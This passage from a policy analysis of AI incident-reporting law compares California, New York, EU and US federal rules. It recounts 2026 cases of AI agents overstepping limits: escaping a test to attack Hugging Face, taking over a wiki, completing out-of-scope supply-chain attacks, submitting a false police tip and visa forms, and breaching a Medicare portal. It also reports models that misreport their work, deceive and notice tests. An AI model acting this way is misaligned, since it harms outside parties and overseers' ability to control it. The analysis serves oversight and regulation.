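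Arnold and Llerena of LawAI, a legal research institute, examined each element of the deception category. The models may well have deceived OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they may instead have just been using every available means to solve the task. At the time of writing, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real business.

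They thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability can make a model's actions more consequential, but so can most improvements in AI, and the limited damage at Hugging Face was far short of 50 deaths.

There is a reasonable argument for a broader reading. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically names autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the breach involved both. An event that did little damage can still be evidence of a large risk of future harm. But it is hard to judge how much the breach should have raised anyone's estimate of that risk. If any evidence of greater capability were enough, nearly every new model would qualify, and the words "materially increased" would have little effect. The narrower reading therefore seems more natural, although a court could disagree.

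Arnold and Llerena's deeper complaint is that a developer often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions until it has investigated. A report is meant to help produce that information, so the duty to report should not depend on already having it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The main legal uncertainty is how far the Act's testing exemption extends. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

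The July breach is easier to bring under the Act because the models reached a real company and included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model. If an unreleased model had escaped alone and engineers had caught it inside OpenAI's own network, containment would have failed in the same way, and the European regulator would have had just as much reason to want to know. But OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the Act didn't require a report. The escape would still have been a control incident under the federal definition, which doesn't require an effect on outsiders.

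### DseWiki and RubyGems

Two smaller events show the effect of uncertainty about which events must be reported in Europe. OpenAI told the European Commission about the takeover of DseWiki, a dormant German wiki, but did not report an attack on RubyGems alleged by outside researchers.

The DseWiki takeover did not clearly produce any of the Act's four outcomes. It did not hurt anybody or disrupt critical infrastructure, and damage to a dormant website is a weak example of serious harm to property. It might count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, but perhaps not a serious one, so Hennis could plausibly doubt that OpenAI had to file the report. No state-law category seems to fit. The federal definition fits better, provided that the agents acted without instructions and that this use of an abandoned site was "significant".

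The RubyGems case is harder because the facts are in dispute. If the researchers are right, agents tried to attack a service that distributes code to many people, and a successful attack could have spread widely. A failed attempt is not obviously a breach under the Code, however important the target. Under the federal definition, the attempt itself would probably be a control incident, because an agent can break its operator's limits even if its attack then fails. If OpenAI is right that the agents were doing harmless tasks, there may have been nothing to report.

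Under all of these rules, the developer is the first to decide what happened. New York's reasonable-belief standard could help in a case like this, because credible outside evidence might oblige a company to report before it had finished its own inquiry, though the standard would not settle who was right. The event would still have to be reportable, and an attempted break-in with no injuries almost certainly is not under New York's current definition.

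OpenAI may have acted in good faith when it reported the abandoned wiki but not the working software registry. A company can report a doubtful event out of caution and omit another because it thinks the accusation is wrong. But if the definition leaves so much to the company's judgement, a regulator cannot safely assume that reported events are more dangerous than unreported ones.

### What each kind of trigger misses

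A reporting trigger based on harm is fairly easy to apply, because companies can usually tell whether someone has died. It also takes little work to administer, because it produces few enough filings for a small agency to handle. The reports can reveal that an AI model caused an injury the public already knew about. For the largest harms, though, Arnold and Llerena are right that a report adds little to what the government already knows. Reports of harm also come too late for the main purpose of early warning, which is to fix a weakness before it injures anyone.

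Vague triggers can cover earlier events, but they give a reluctant company many grounds for not reporting. The problem is worse when a law requires several uncertain conditions to be met together. Suppose a company's lawyers think that each of the three elements of the deception category is 70% likely to apply, and that the elements are independent. The chance that all three apply is then only about 34%, so the lawyers could advise against reporting even though they think each element probably applies. Real legal judgements are not independent in this way, but the example shows how individually reasonable conditions can combine to create a very narrow duty to report.

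A broad trigger has the opposite problem, since a regulator may receive more reports than it can read. How serious this is depends on what companies have to report. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author thinks the true number is over 80. That would be about eight to 20 a month across four of the largest developers. These numbers are rough, they come from someone whose company sells security services, and a legal duty would presumably bring out more cases, but even a small office could read that many short reports.

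Attempts, however, may be too common to report separately. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Anthropic's review of its own tests covered more than 140,000 runs. If even 1% of those had contained an attempt to get round a restriction, reporting each one separately would have produced more than 1,400 reports from one company. The regulator would probably have learned very little from most of them.

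This suggests requiring a report when an agent gets past a safeguard, rather than when someone is injured or whenever an agent acts suspiciously. An escape from a sandbox shows that a particular safeguard failed. If the agent is blocked and gives up, that is mostly evidence that the safeguard works, although a sudden rise in such attempts could be important.

How many events a law should cover also depends on how much work each report takes. Arnold and Llerena note that state laws require little more than the date and a brief description, so legislators can cover more events. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for duties that demand much more from companies. This is sensible, but it means that anyone who wants both a very broad trigger and very detailed reports has to explain who will read all the reports.

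### Proposed changes

#### Removing the injury condition

The simplest way to fix the state laws is to remove the injury conditions. Arnold and Llerena argue that theft of a model and loss of control should be reportable even if they cause no harm. California could largely achieve this by deleting the references to death and bodily injury that it added late in the drafting of SB 53. The Hugging Face breach would then have a good chance of qualifying as a loss of control.

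SB 53 does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a developer loses control as soon as a model leaves its sandbox or only if the developer then struggles to stop it. Arnold and Llerena want loss of control and deception to be sufficient for a report but not necessary, partly because both are hard to prove. They would require reports of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

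That is a good principle for choosing categories but probably too loose to be a legal trigger by itself, because a company can always claim that an event did not surprise it. The federal definition of a control incident is more usable. It covers cases where an agent did something significant that nobody had told it to do and that broke a limit set for it. Lawmakers who borrowed it would need to define "significant", for instance by automatically including any unauthorised access to an outside system and any escape from a test environment. They should probably also require developers to report an incident without waiting to rule out prompt injection.

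#### Training, testing and near misses

Arnold and Llerena also want more attention to models that the public cannot use. Developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Incident reporting rules would need different changes in California and the EU to address this. California's law already covers internal use, so the main problem is its severity threshold. The EU's list of reportable events is broader, but the exemption for testing may exclude some of them. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are discussing whether to update the Act for models still in testing.

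A reporting duty that covers testing needs an exception for behaviour that a test deliberately provokes. Otherwise a developer that looks hard for deception would file more reports than one that does not look. But the exception should cover only behaviour that stays within the test. If engineers ask a model to attack a dummy server and it does so, they have learned about its capabilities and need not report it. The developer should still report an attack on a real server, even if it happened while engineers were testing the model's hacking ability.

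Near misses are the hardest addition. They are valuable for the reason the federal agencies give, but "reasonably foreseeable" covers a lot when agents make thousands of attempts at a task. A more practical rule would require individual reports of the few cases where only the last safeguard prevented an escape or an attack on an outsider, and accept totals for the rest. Arnold and Llerena would let companies aggregate and anonymise some reports, and the Code of Practice already accepts aggregate data on near misses as part of a serious incident report.

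#### Attempts to evade oversight

The Senate bill on attempts to evade human oversight would cover some events that California's deception category misses, because an attempt would not have to succeed or show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Its weakness is that it can be hard to decide what counts as an attempt. A model that disables its own monitoring has clearly done something worth reporting. The decision is harder when a model writes about disabling its monitoring but does not do it, and harder still when a model finds an unmonitored route by accident. A workable version would have to specify what an agent must do, or companies and regulators will argue about a model's intentions.

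In California, state agencies also recommended wider incident reporting in November, and OpenAI has suggested an amendment to SB 53. The three events of the summer are a useful test of any new wording. It should clearly cover the Hugging Face event, make it possible to tell without a lawyer whether the DseWiki event must be reported, and require a developer to respond to credible outside evidence of something like the alleged RubyGems attack.

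#### Letting the regulator revise the list

Any list written in 2026 will probably miss some of the important events of 2028. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose giving regulators a narrow power to refine the categories. Regulators could remove categories as well as add them, since some events will no longer need individual reports once everyone understands them. One objection is that companies need to know their duties in advance, and that an agency under political pressure after a scandal might add far too much. Notice periods, public consultation and limits written into the statute would reduce these problems, but they would also make the list slower to change.

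New York already has part of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may not be able to use that authority to make harmless escapes reportable, because the injury conditions are in the statute. Agencies can usually clarify a statute's definition but cannot remove a condition that legislators wrote into it.

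California has less flexibility. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law does not require it to review "critical safety incident". Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least equivalent to California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and would violate state law if it chose that standard and failed to meet it. The October guidance covers more kinds of event than SB 53, but it is voluntary and may not count as equivalent. Even if it did, it would bind only the developers that opted in, and those are probably not the ones whose failure to report most worries the state. Changing which events all developers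 must report would require legislation.

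## Reporting model behaviour when nothing has gone wrong

Even a much longer list of reportable events would miss a lot of what developers know about their models, because many safety signals are test results rather than events. Suppose a developer gives each new model the same 1,000 tasks, and the share on which the model gives a false account of its work rises from 2% to 4% to 8% over three models. No incident has occurred, no safeguard has failed, and no single false account is worth reporting. But a regulator would want to know that the rate had doubled twice, especially if the developer was about to let the third model work unsupervised.

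The California, New York and Illinois laws exempt tests designed to elicit deception and have no category for a model that does more than its user authorised. Test results of these kinds therefore need another route to the regulator.

One such route is a *periodic report*, due on fixed dates whether or not anything has gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena think periodic reports become more attractive as attention moves to models the public cannot use, because those models may have no release date to attach a report to. They add that evaluation organisations such as METR favour periodic reports because such reports save time and remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. California and the EU each have a version.

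### California's internal-use summaries

Under SB 53, large developers send the state quarterly summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. A developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing.

The statute leaves the contents of a summary almost entirely to the company. It does not require the summary to name the tests, give their results or describe the safeguards in place. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer could find that its new model deceives people twice as often as the last one, decide in good faith that this does not create a risk on that scale, and leave the finding out.

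The word "any" is also a weakness, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Another part of the law partly makes up for this. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the safety framework that large developers must publish has to address the risk of a model getting around oversight. Kodama and Chen note that the promises in a framework are legally binding. A developer that promises to assess its internal use every quarter therefore has to do it, but the developer decides how much to promise.

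SB 53 sets more requirements for what developers tell the public than for what they put in the confidential summary. An analysis by the California Legislature explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This is the wrong way round, because companies can safely give more detail in the confidential summary.

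### Model Reports under the EU Code

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a much fuller document called a Safety and Security Model Report. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most capable models, sets out the contents. They include:

- the model's capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do)
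- a detailed justification for treating its systemic risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
- all test results relevant to those risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- available reports from outside evaluators
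- plans for developing the model over the next six months, including how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code names four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, and defines it to include a model noticing that it is being tested and deliberately underperforming. A rising rate of deception therefore clearly belongs in a Model Report, whereas in California, whether to report it depends on the developer's view of catastrophic risk.

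The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but does not have to include the test results, so the regulator may not receive them until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

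Signatories must then update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model they have already assessed. They must update sooner if they have reason to believe the original justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed the model's behaviour or because a similar model has been involved in a near miss. The company sends each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

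Signatories can redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. But they can leave out test results that they consider irrelevant to systemic risk, and smaller companies can give less detail. The biggest gap is that a developer does not have to submit a Model Report for a model it never puts on the market. The Code requires lighter tests throughout development but sets no separate deadline for sending the results to the AI Office.

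### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

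The model had also got better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The same change could therefore make a model more useful and less safe, and a developer would find this out only by testing.

These results are a good example of a safety signal without a known incident. A leading developer thought them serious enough to cancel a launch, so a reporting system meant to give early warning should presumably capture them. The table shows whether each regime would have done so.

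| Duty | Did OpenAI have to report the results? | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Almost certainly not, because no known harm occurred and the law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it | Cal OES |
| California internal-use summary | Only if OpenAI used them in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and then only in summary | Cal OES, in confidence |
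| California transparency report | No, because OpenAI did not deploy the model | The public |
| New York and Illinois incident reports | No, because the definition is the same as California's (and New York's law was not yet in force) | The state |
| EU Model Report for GPT-6.1 Astra | No, because the model never reached the market | AI Office |
| EU update to the Model Report for GPT-6 Astra | Probably not, but arguable | AI Office |
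| US federal guidance | No, because it is voluntary and came out in October | Centres at NIST and the NSA |

The California summary is the most likely route. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so its staff presumably continued to run it. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, the default schedule would have required a summary by about the end of the year. But OpenAI could have complied by stating that it had assessed the risk and found it low, without mentioning deception.

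In the EU, the argument for a duty to report depends on how the Code counts versions of a model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, and if it offers that model in the EU, it must give the AI Office a current Model Report. The Code generally treats different versions of a model, including the most advanced, as one model, and its definition of "use" covers the developer's own use. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore count as a new version of GPT-6 Astra with changed propensities, which is one of the Code's examples of a reason to update the report. The counterargument is that an update is due only if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and shelving the worse version, GPT-6.1 Astra, arguably leaves those reasons intact. This seems to be the stronger argument, although it would weaken if OpenAI used the shelved model widely inside the company.

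The next model's report might not fill the gap either. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. A Model Report must describe how a model differs from others that the developer has made available on the market, so the required comparison would be with GPT-6 Astra and would skip GPT-6.1. This could hide a problem that a developer has only partly fixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the problems in GPT-6.1. A regulator with results for all three models could see whether the problem had shrunk since September or stayed the same.

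The public learned about GPT-6.1 because OpenAI talked to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the newspaper did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse. "More deceptive" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 30%, and a regulator would respond very differently to each. The AI Office could have asked OpenAI for the figures after reading the news, but under the Code it would not have received them automatically.

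### What a behaviour report should contain

A useful report on a model's behaviour would define the behaviour, give the number of trials, state the rate with its uncertainty, record which safeguards were on, and show the change since the last model. Published tests of GPT-6 Astra show why each is necessary.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its public release. AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people's systems depend on, against targets outside the scope of the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

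#### The behaviour

By contrast, OpenAI found in its own test that, when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also reported that, in a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

All three results could be correct, because they measure different things. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. A weaker model that attempts as many attacks but fails more often will have a lower rate. A report should therefore count attempts and completed actions separately. A heading such as "actions outside scope" is too vague, since a company could put either the 0% or the 29.2% under it.

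The definition also has to cover permission. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. Whether an attack after such a reply counts as unauthorised is debatable, so a developer should decide before running the test, to avoid choosing the answer that gives the better figure.

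#### Trials and uncertainty

Press accounts of AISI's findings gave percentages without the number of runs, which greatly affects how precise those percentages are. If AISI ran both models the same number of times, it must have run each at least 48 times to produce both percentages. With 48 runs each, GPT-6 Astra would have attacked 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol three times. The table compares that case with a hypothetical test ten times as large. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the true rates compatible with each result, and assume the runs were independent.

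| Hypothetical runs per model | GPT-6 Astra (29.2%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (6.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18% to 43% | 2% to 17% |
| 480 | 25% to 33% | 4% to 9% |

Even the small test would be fairly good evidence that the newer model attacked more often, but weak evidence of how much more often. The true rates could be nearly equal or differ by a factor of 20.

A rate of zero takes even more care to interpret. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no attacks, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI used a smaller set of tests for it. If AISI had done only 20 runs, a model with a true rate of 6.3% would still have had about a 27% chance of completing no attacks, so the result would not on its own show that GPT-5.5 was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

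AISI gave fuller counts when it investigated a security incident in its own testing. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the tests, all in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had used Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, so the share of runs with such actions was apparently nine in 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and one in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers need the total number of runs to tell whether Mythos 5 broke the limits more often or AISI just tested it more. They also need the number of runs in which a model broke the limits, because one run can include several such actions.

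#### Safeguards and test conditions

AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the 29.2% rate shows what the model tends to do when the filters are missing or fail, not what a customer should expect. This matters because developers sometimes remove the filters, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A regulator also needs the rate with safeguards on, since the difference shows how much the developer relies on them. The Code already requires a version of this comparison.

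The report should also include the instructions given to the model. AISI rewrote its instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Occasional attacks after clear instructions may be more worrying than frequent attacks after vague ones, and a single combined rate would hide this difference.

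Models can also notice that they are being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its results, and it could bias them in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation can do harm. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. If a model's rate of misbehaviour falls while its awareness of tests rises, the developer should not claim an improvement without other evidence. Reports should therefore estimate how often the model seemed to recognise the test.

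#### Change since the last model

The developer should run the old and new models on the same tests, with the same tools, instructions and safeguards. Otherwise, a change in the rate may only reflect a change in the test. When a developer improves a test, it should rerun the old model on the new version so that results remain comparable over time. The comparison should include both the last model the developer released and the last one it seriously tested for release. The record would then have included GPT-6.1 Astra.

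The Code comes fairly close to this. It requires signatories to explain how they ran and scored each test and how scores compare across versions of a model. But it mentions sample size and statistical significance only as possible ways to show that a test is sound. A short standard form for a few behaviours, such as deceiving the user, exceeding authorised scope and evading monitoring, would add little work for developers that already run such tests. Comparing rates across companies is harder because their tests differ, but a consistent series from one company is useful by itself.

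### Whether reporting discourages testing

The main objection is that a duty to report only bad findings, such as deception, encourages companies to test less or to choose tests that their models will probably pass. Arnold and Llerena accept this objection for laws that require companies to report risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for the assessments. SB 53's internal-use summary has this weakness, except where a company's own framework commits it to more.

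The EU Code strengthens developers' incentive not to look for problems, because a signatory that finds one may have to do much more than report it. If a signatory finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, the Code requires it to fix the problem before proceeding, and if necessary to withhold the model. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved it, so companies do not always give in to this incentive. But one well-publicised case doesn't show how often other companies have given in.

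The usual proposal for removing the incentive to avoid testing is to require minimum testing and fixed reporting dates. Fixed dates do stop a company from staying silent about tests it has not run. If a quarterly report must include a result for each listed behaviour, a company that has not tested has to leave a visible blank. It also cannot put off a test until after a launch, or avoid reporting by cancelling the launch.

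Minimum testing is a less complete answer, because companies can do a required test badly. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's full abilities, limit the risk that the model hides them, and give qualified testers enough time. It suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators. Under these rules, a careless test would breach the Code. But AISI's and OpenAI's results for the same two models show how much results depend on the choice of test, even when nobody is careless. A company that wanted a reassuring figure could therefore get one by choosing a suitable test, even if it ran that test honestly.

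Minimum requirements also do not help voluntary research. The most valuable finding may come from an engineer who tries something not on any list, but a duty to report the result could make managers less willing to approve the experiment. A fixed list of behaviours will never cover failures that earlier models have not shown, and AISI noted that fully assessing a model requires spotting these.

The reply answers the strongest form of the objection, that a company will run no tests, but not the weaker form, that it will test selectively. The remaining incentive to test selectively is probably manageable if a high rate does not itself lead to a fine and if someone outside the company can repeat some of the tests. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government verifies their claims, and conclude that California needs to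 strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. A regulator could choose a few tests from each report without warning and have an independent evaluator rerun them, including on models the company has decided not to release.

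## Setting deadlines and the contents of each report

A periodic report is due on a known date, but an incident report is due within a set time after some starting point. In California, New York and the EU, that starting point is when the developer learns of the event. The choice of starting point can matter more than the number of days allowed, because in the best-documented cases of 2026 most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew what its model had done.

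### Three intervals

*Detection time* runs from the event until the developer notices it. *Regulator notice time* runs from detection until the developer tells a public authority. *Affected-party notice time* runs from detection until the developer tells the owners of the systems or data that the model touched. Hoefer likewise counts at least three periods in the best-known case, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia.

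A deadline that runs from discovery limits only the time between discovering an event and reporting it. If a developer takes D days to notice an event and the law then allows R days to report it, the regulator may wait D + R days, of which the law limits only R. However short the deadline, a developer that never reads the logs of its own tests could comply indefinitely, because it would never discover anything to report.

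The California and EU deadlines also apply only to reports to authorities, so a developer could meet them without telling the affected party.

### Philadelphia, the visa applications and Medicare

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but had not forbidden submitting forms. The police department's spam filter caught the tip, so investigators never saw it.

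Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The full delay was 81 days, and telling the police as soon as Anthropic found the tip would have shortened it by only nine.

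Anthropic's models also filed 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted it. The applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2025. The 2025 date is probably a mistake, because MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. Anthropic contacted officials about them on 8 October.

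The third case is the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later by TechRadar's count. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, which would put the discovery around 10 August. On that timeline, OpenAI took about 54 days to detect the breach and about 30 more to report it.

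| Case | Detection time | Affected-party notice time | Total wait for the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Medicare portal | About 54 days | About 30 days | 84 days |
| Visa application in May | Four to five months | About 10 days | Four to five months |
| Visa applications in August | About four to eight weeks | About 10 days | About five to ten weeks |

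The visa figures are based on the assumption that Anthropic found all the applications in late September. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a White House statement giving that date for various incidents involving government systems.

Regulator notice time is harder to measure, because no regulator clearly had a right to a report. These events injured nobody and did not come close to California's other thresholds, so Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly did not have to report them to Cal OES. Anthropic did tell the White House about its cases on 9 October, 11 days after it found the Philadelphia tip. In the Medicare and visa cases, the affected party was a government body, but it might not have heard about a report made to another part of government. OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox, so the people who ran the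 portal may have learned of the breach even later. A rule on notifying affected parties should probably count a notice as given only once someone has acknowledged receiving it.

### The deadlines compared

| Regime | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | Binding |
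| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, starting at the latest when the developer has enough information for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | State of New York | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | Voluntary way of complying with a binding Act |
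| SAFE | Four business days | Participants in the exchange | Draft industry proposal |
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Federal government and affected parties | Demand with no stated penalty |

California's 24-hour rule requires the developer to tell an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident", according to the text on CounselStack. That authority may be a local police force, in which case Cal OES could wait up to 15 days for its own report of the most urgent kind of event. The police are the right people to call if someone is about to be hurt, but they are unlikely to recognise a problem that other AI companies share. The developer could send Cal OES the same message with little extra work.

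The EU scale gives developers less time to report a cyberattack than a death, probably because officials can still limit an attack or an infrastructure failure while it is spreading. A death has already happened, and it may take several days to work out whether a model contributed to it. The drawback is that developers have to classify a harm before they know their deadline. On the second day of an outage, a developer may not know whether the outage counts as a serious and irreversible disruption (two days) or only as serious damage to property (15 days).

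SAFE, short for Shared AI Findings Exchange, would have companies share reports with each other. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group associated with the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed it in August (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*), by which time the alliance had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*). The draft also covers near misses and includes notice to affected organisations, which the state laws' incident reports do not. Its deadline is four business days, the same as the US rule on public companies' cybersecurity disclosures, or six calendar days when a weekend intervenes.

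The table gives the longest wait each rule would have allowed if its period had applied to telling the affected party in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases. It includes the 48-hour limit that California's agencies recommended in November.

| Rule, running from discovery | Philadelphia | Medicare (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 81 days | 84 days |
| 15 days | 87 days | 69 days |
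| Four business days | 76 days | 58 to 60 days |
| 72 hours | 75 days | 57 days |
| 48 hours | 74 days | 56 days |
| Immediately | 72 days | 54 days |

Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit with six days to spare, yet the police waited 81 days. Under a 72-hour limit, the police would have been told only six days sooner, and Australia about 27 days sooner, because OpenAI spent much longer deciding what to say once it knew. A deadline that runs from discovery is therefore worth having, but mostly for companies that delay reporting what they know. Cutting California's limit from 15 days to 48 hours would reduce that delay, but most of the total delay in both cases would remain.

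The deadline also depends on what counts as discovery. Under SB 53, the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company that noticed irregular activity, as OpenAI did in May, could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. New York's reasonable-belief standard leaves less room for this argument. Even under that standard, the reporting period in Philadelphia would not have begun before 28 September, because Anthropic apparently suspected nothing until then.

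### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October, the same day Anthropic published its account of these cases, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent it from happening again. The force said this process was "not optional". President Trump had created the force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, five days earlier to coordinate federal AI strategy.

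The statement probably did not create a legal duty. A duty to report normally comes from a statute, a regulation made under one, or a contract, and a White House statement is none of these. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, pointed out that the force had not said what penalties a company would face for staying silent. Clayton's remarks on 17 October also suggest that reporting was not yet mandatory. MeriTalk reported that he cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting.

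Companies may well comply anyway. Six of them had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and Clayton said the government now had to make sure those commitments led to action. A company that wants federal contracts or hopes to avoid new regulation has good reason not to be caught hiding an incident from the president's task force. But this pressure depends on the administration's attention and is weakest for an incident that only the company knows about.

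"Immediately" is also hard to apply without a definition. It could mean within an hour of the first odd log entry or as soon as lawyers have confirmed the facts. Anthropic told the force about its cases 11 days after finding the Philadelphia tip. That is not immediate in the ordinary sense, although the demand did not yet exist when Anthropic found the tip. A fixed number of hours would be easier to follow and enforce.

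The federal process was still at an early stage in late 2026. Hoefer reports that the force held its first formal meeting in mid-October and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how laboratories should report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The force has 120 days from its creation to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. MeriTalk reported in November that NIST was planning to examine what AI incident reports should contain.

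Until that process exists, the main federal channel for AI-specific reports is the voluntary one to the NIST and NSA centres. The October guidance also asks developers to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. This partly fills a gap in the administration's earlier framework for advanced models. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released.

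A Senate bill would make part of this compulsory by requiring large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours started at discovery, slow detection would still delay reports.

### Shortening detection time

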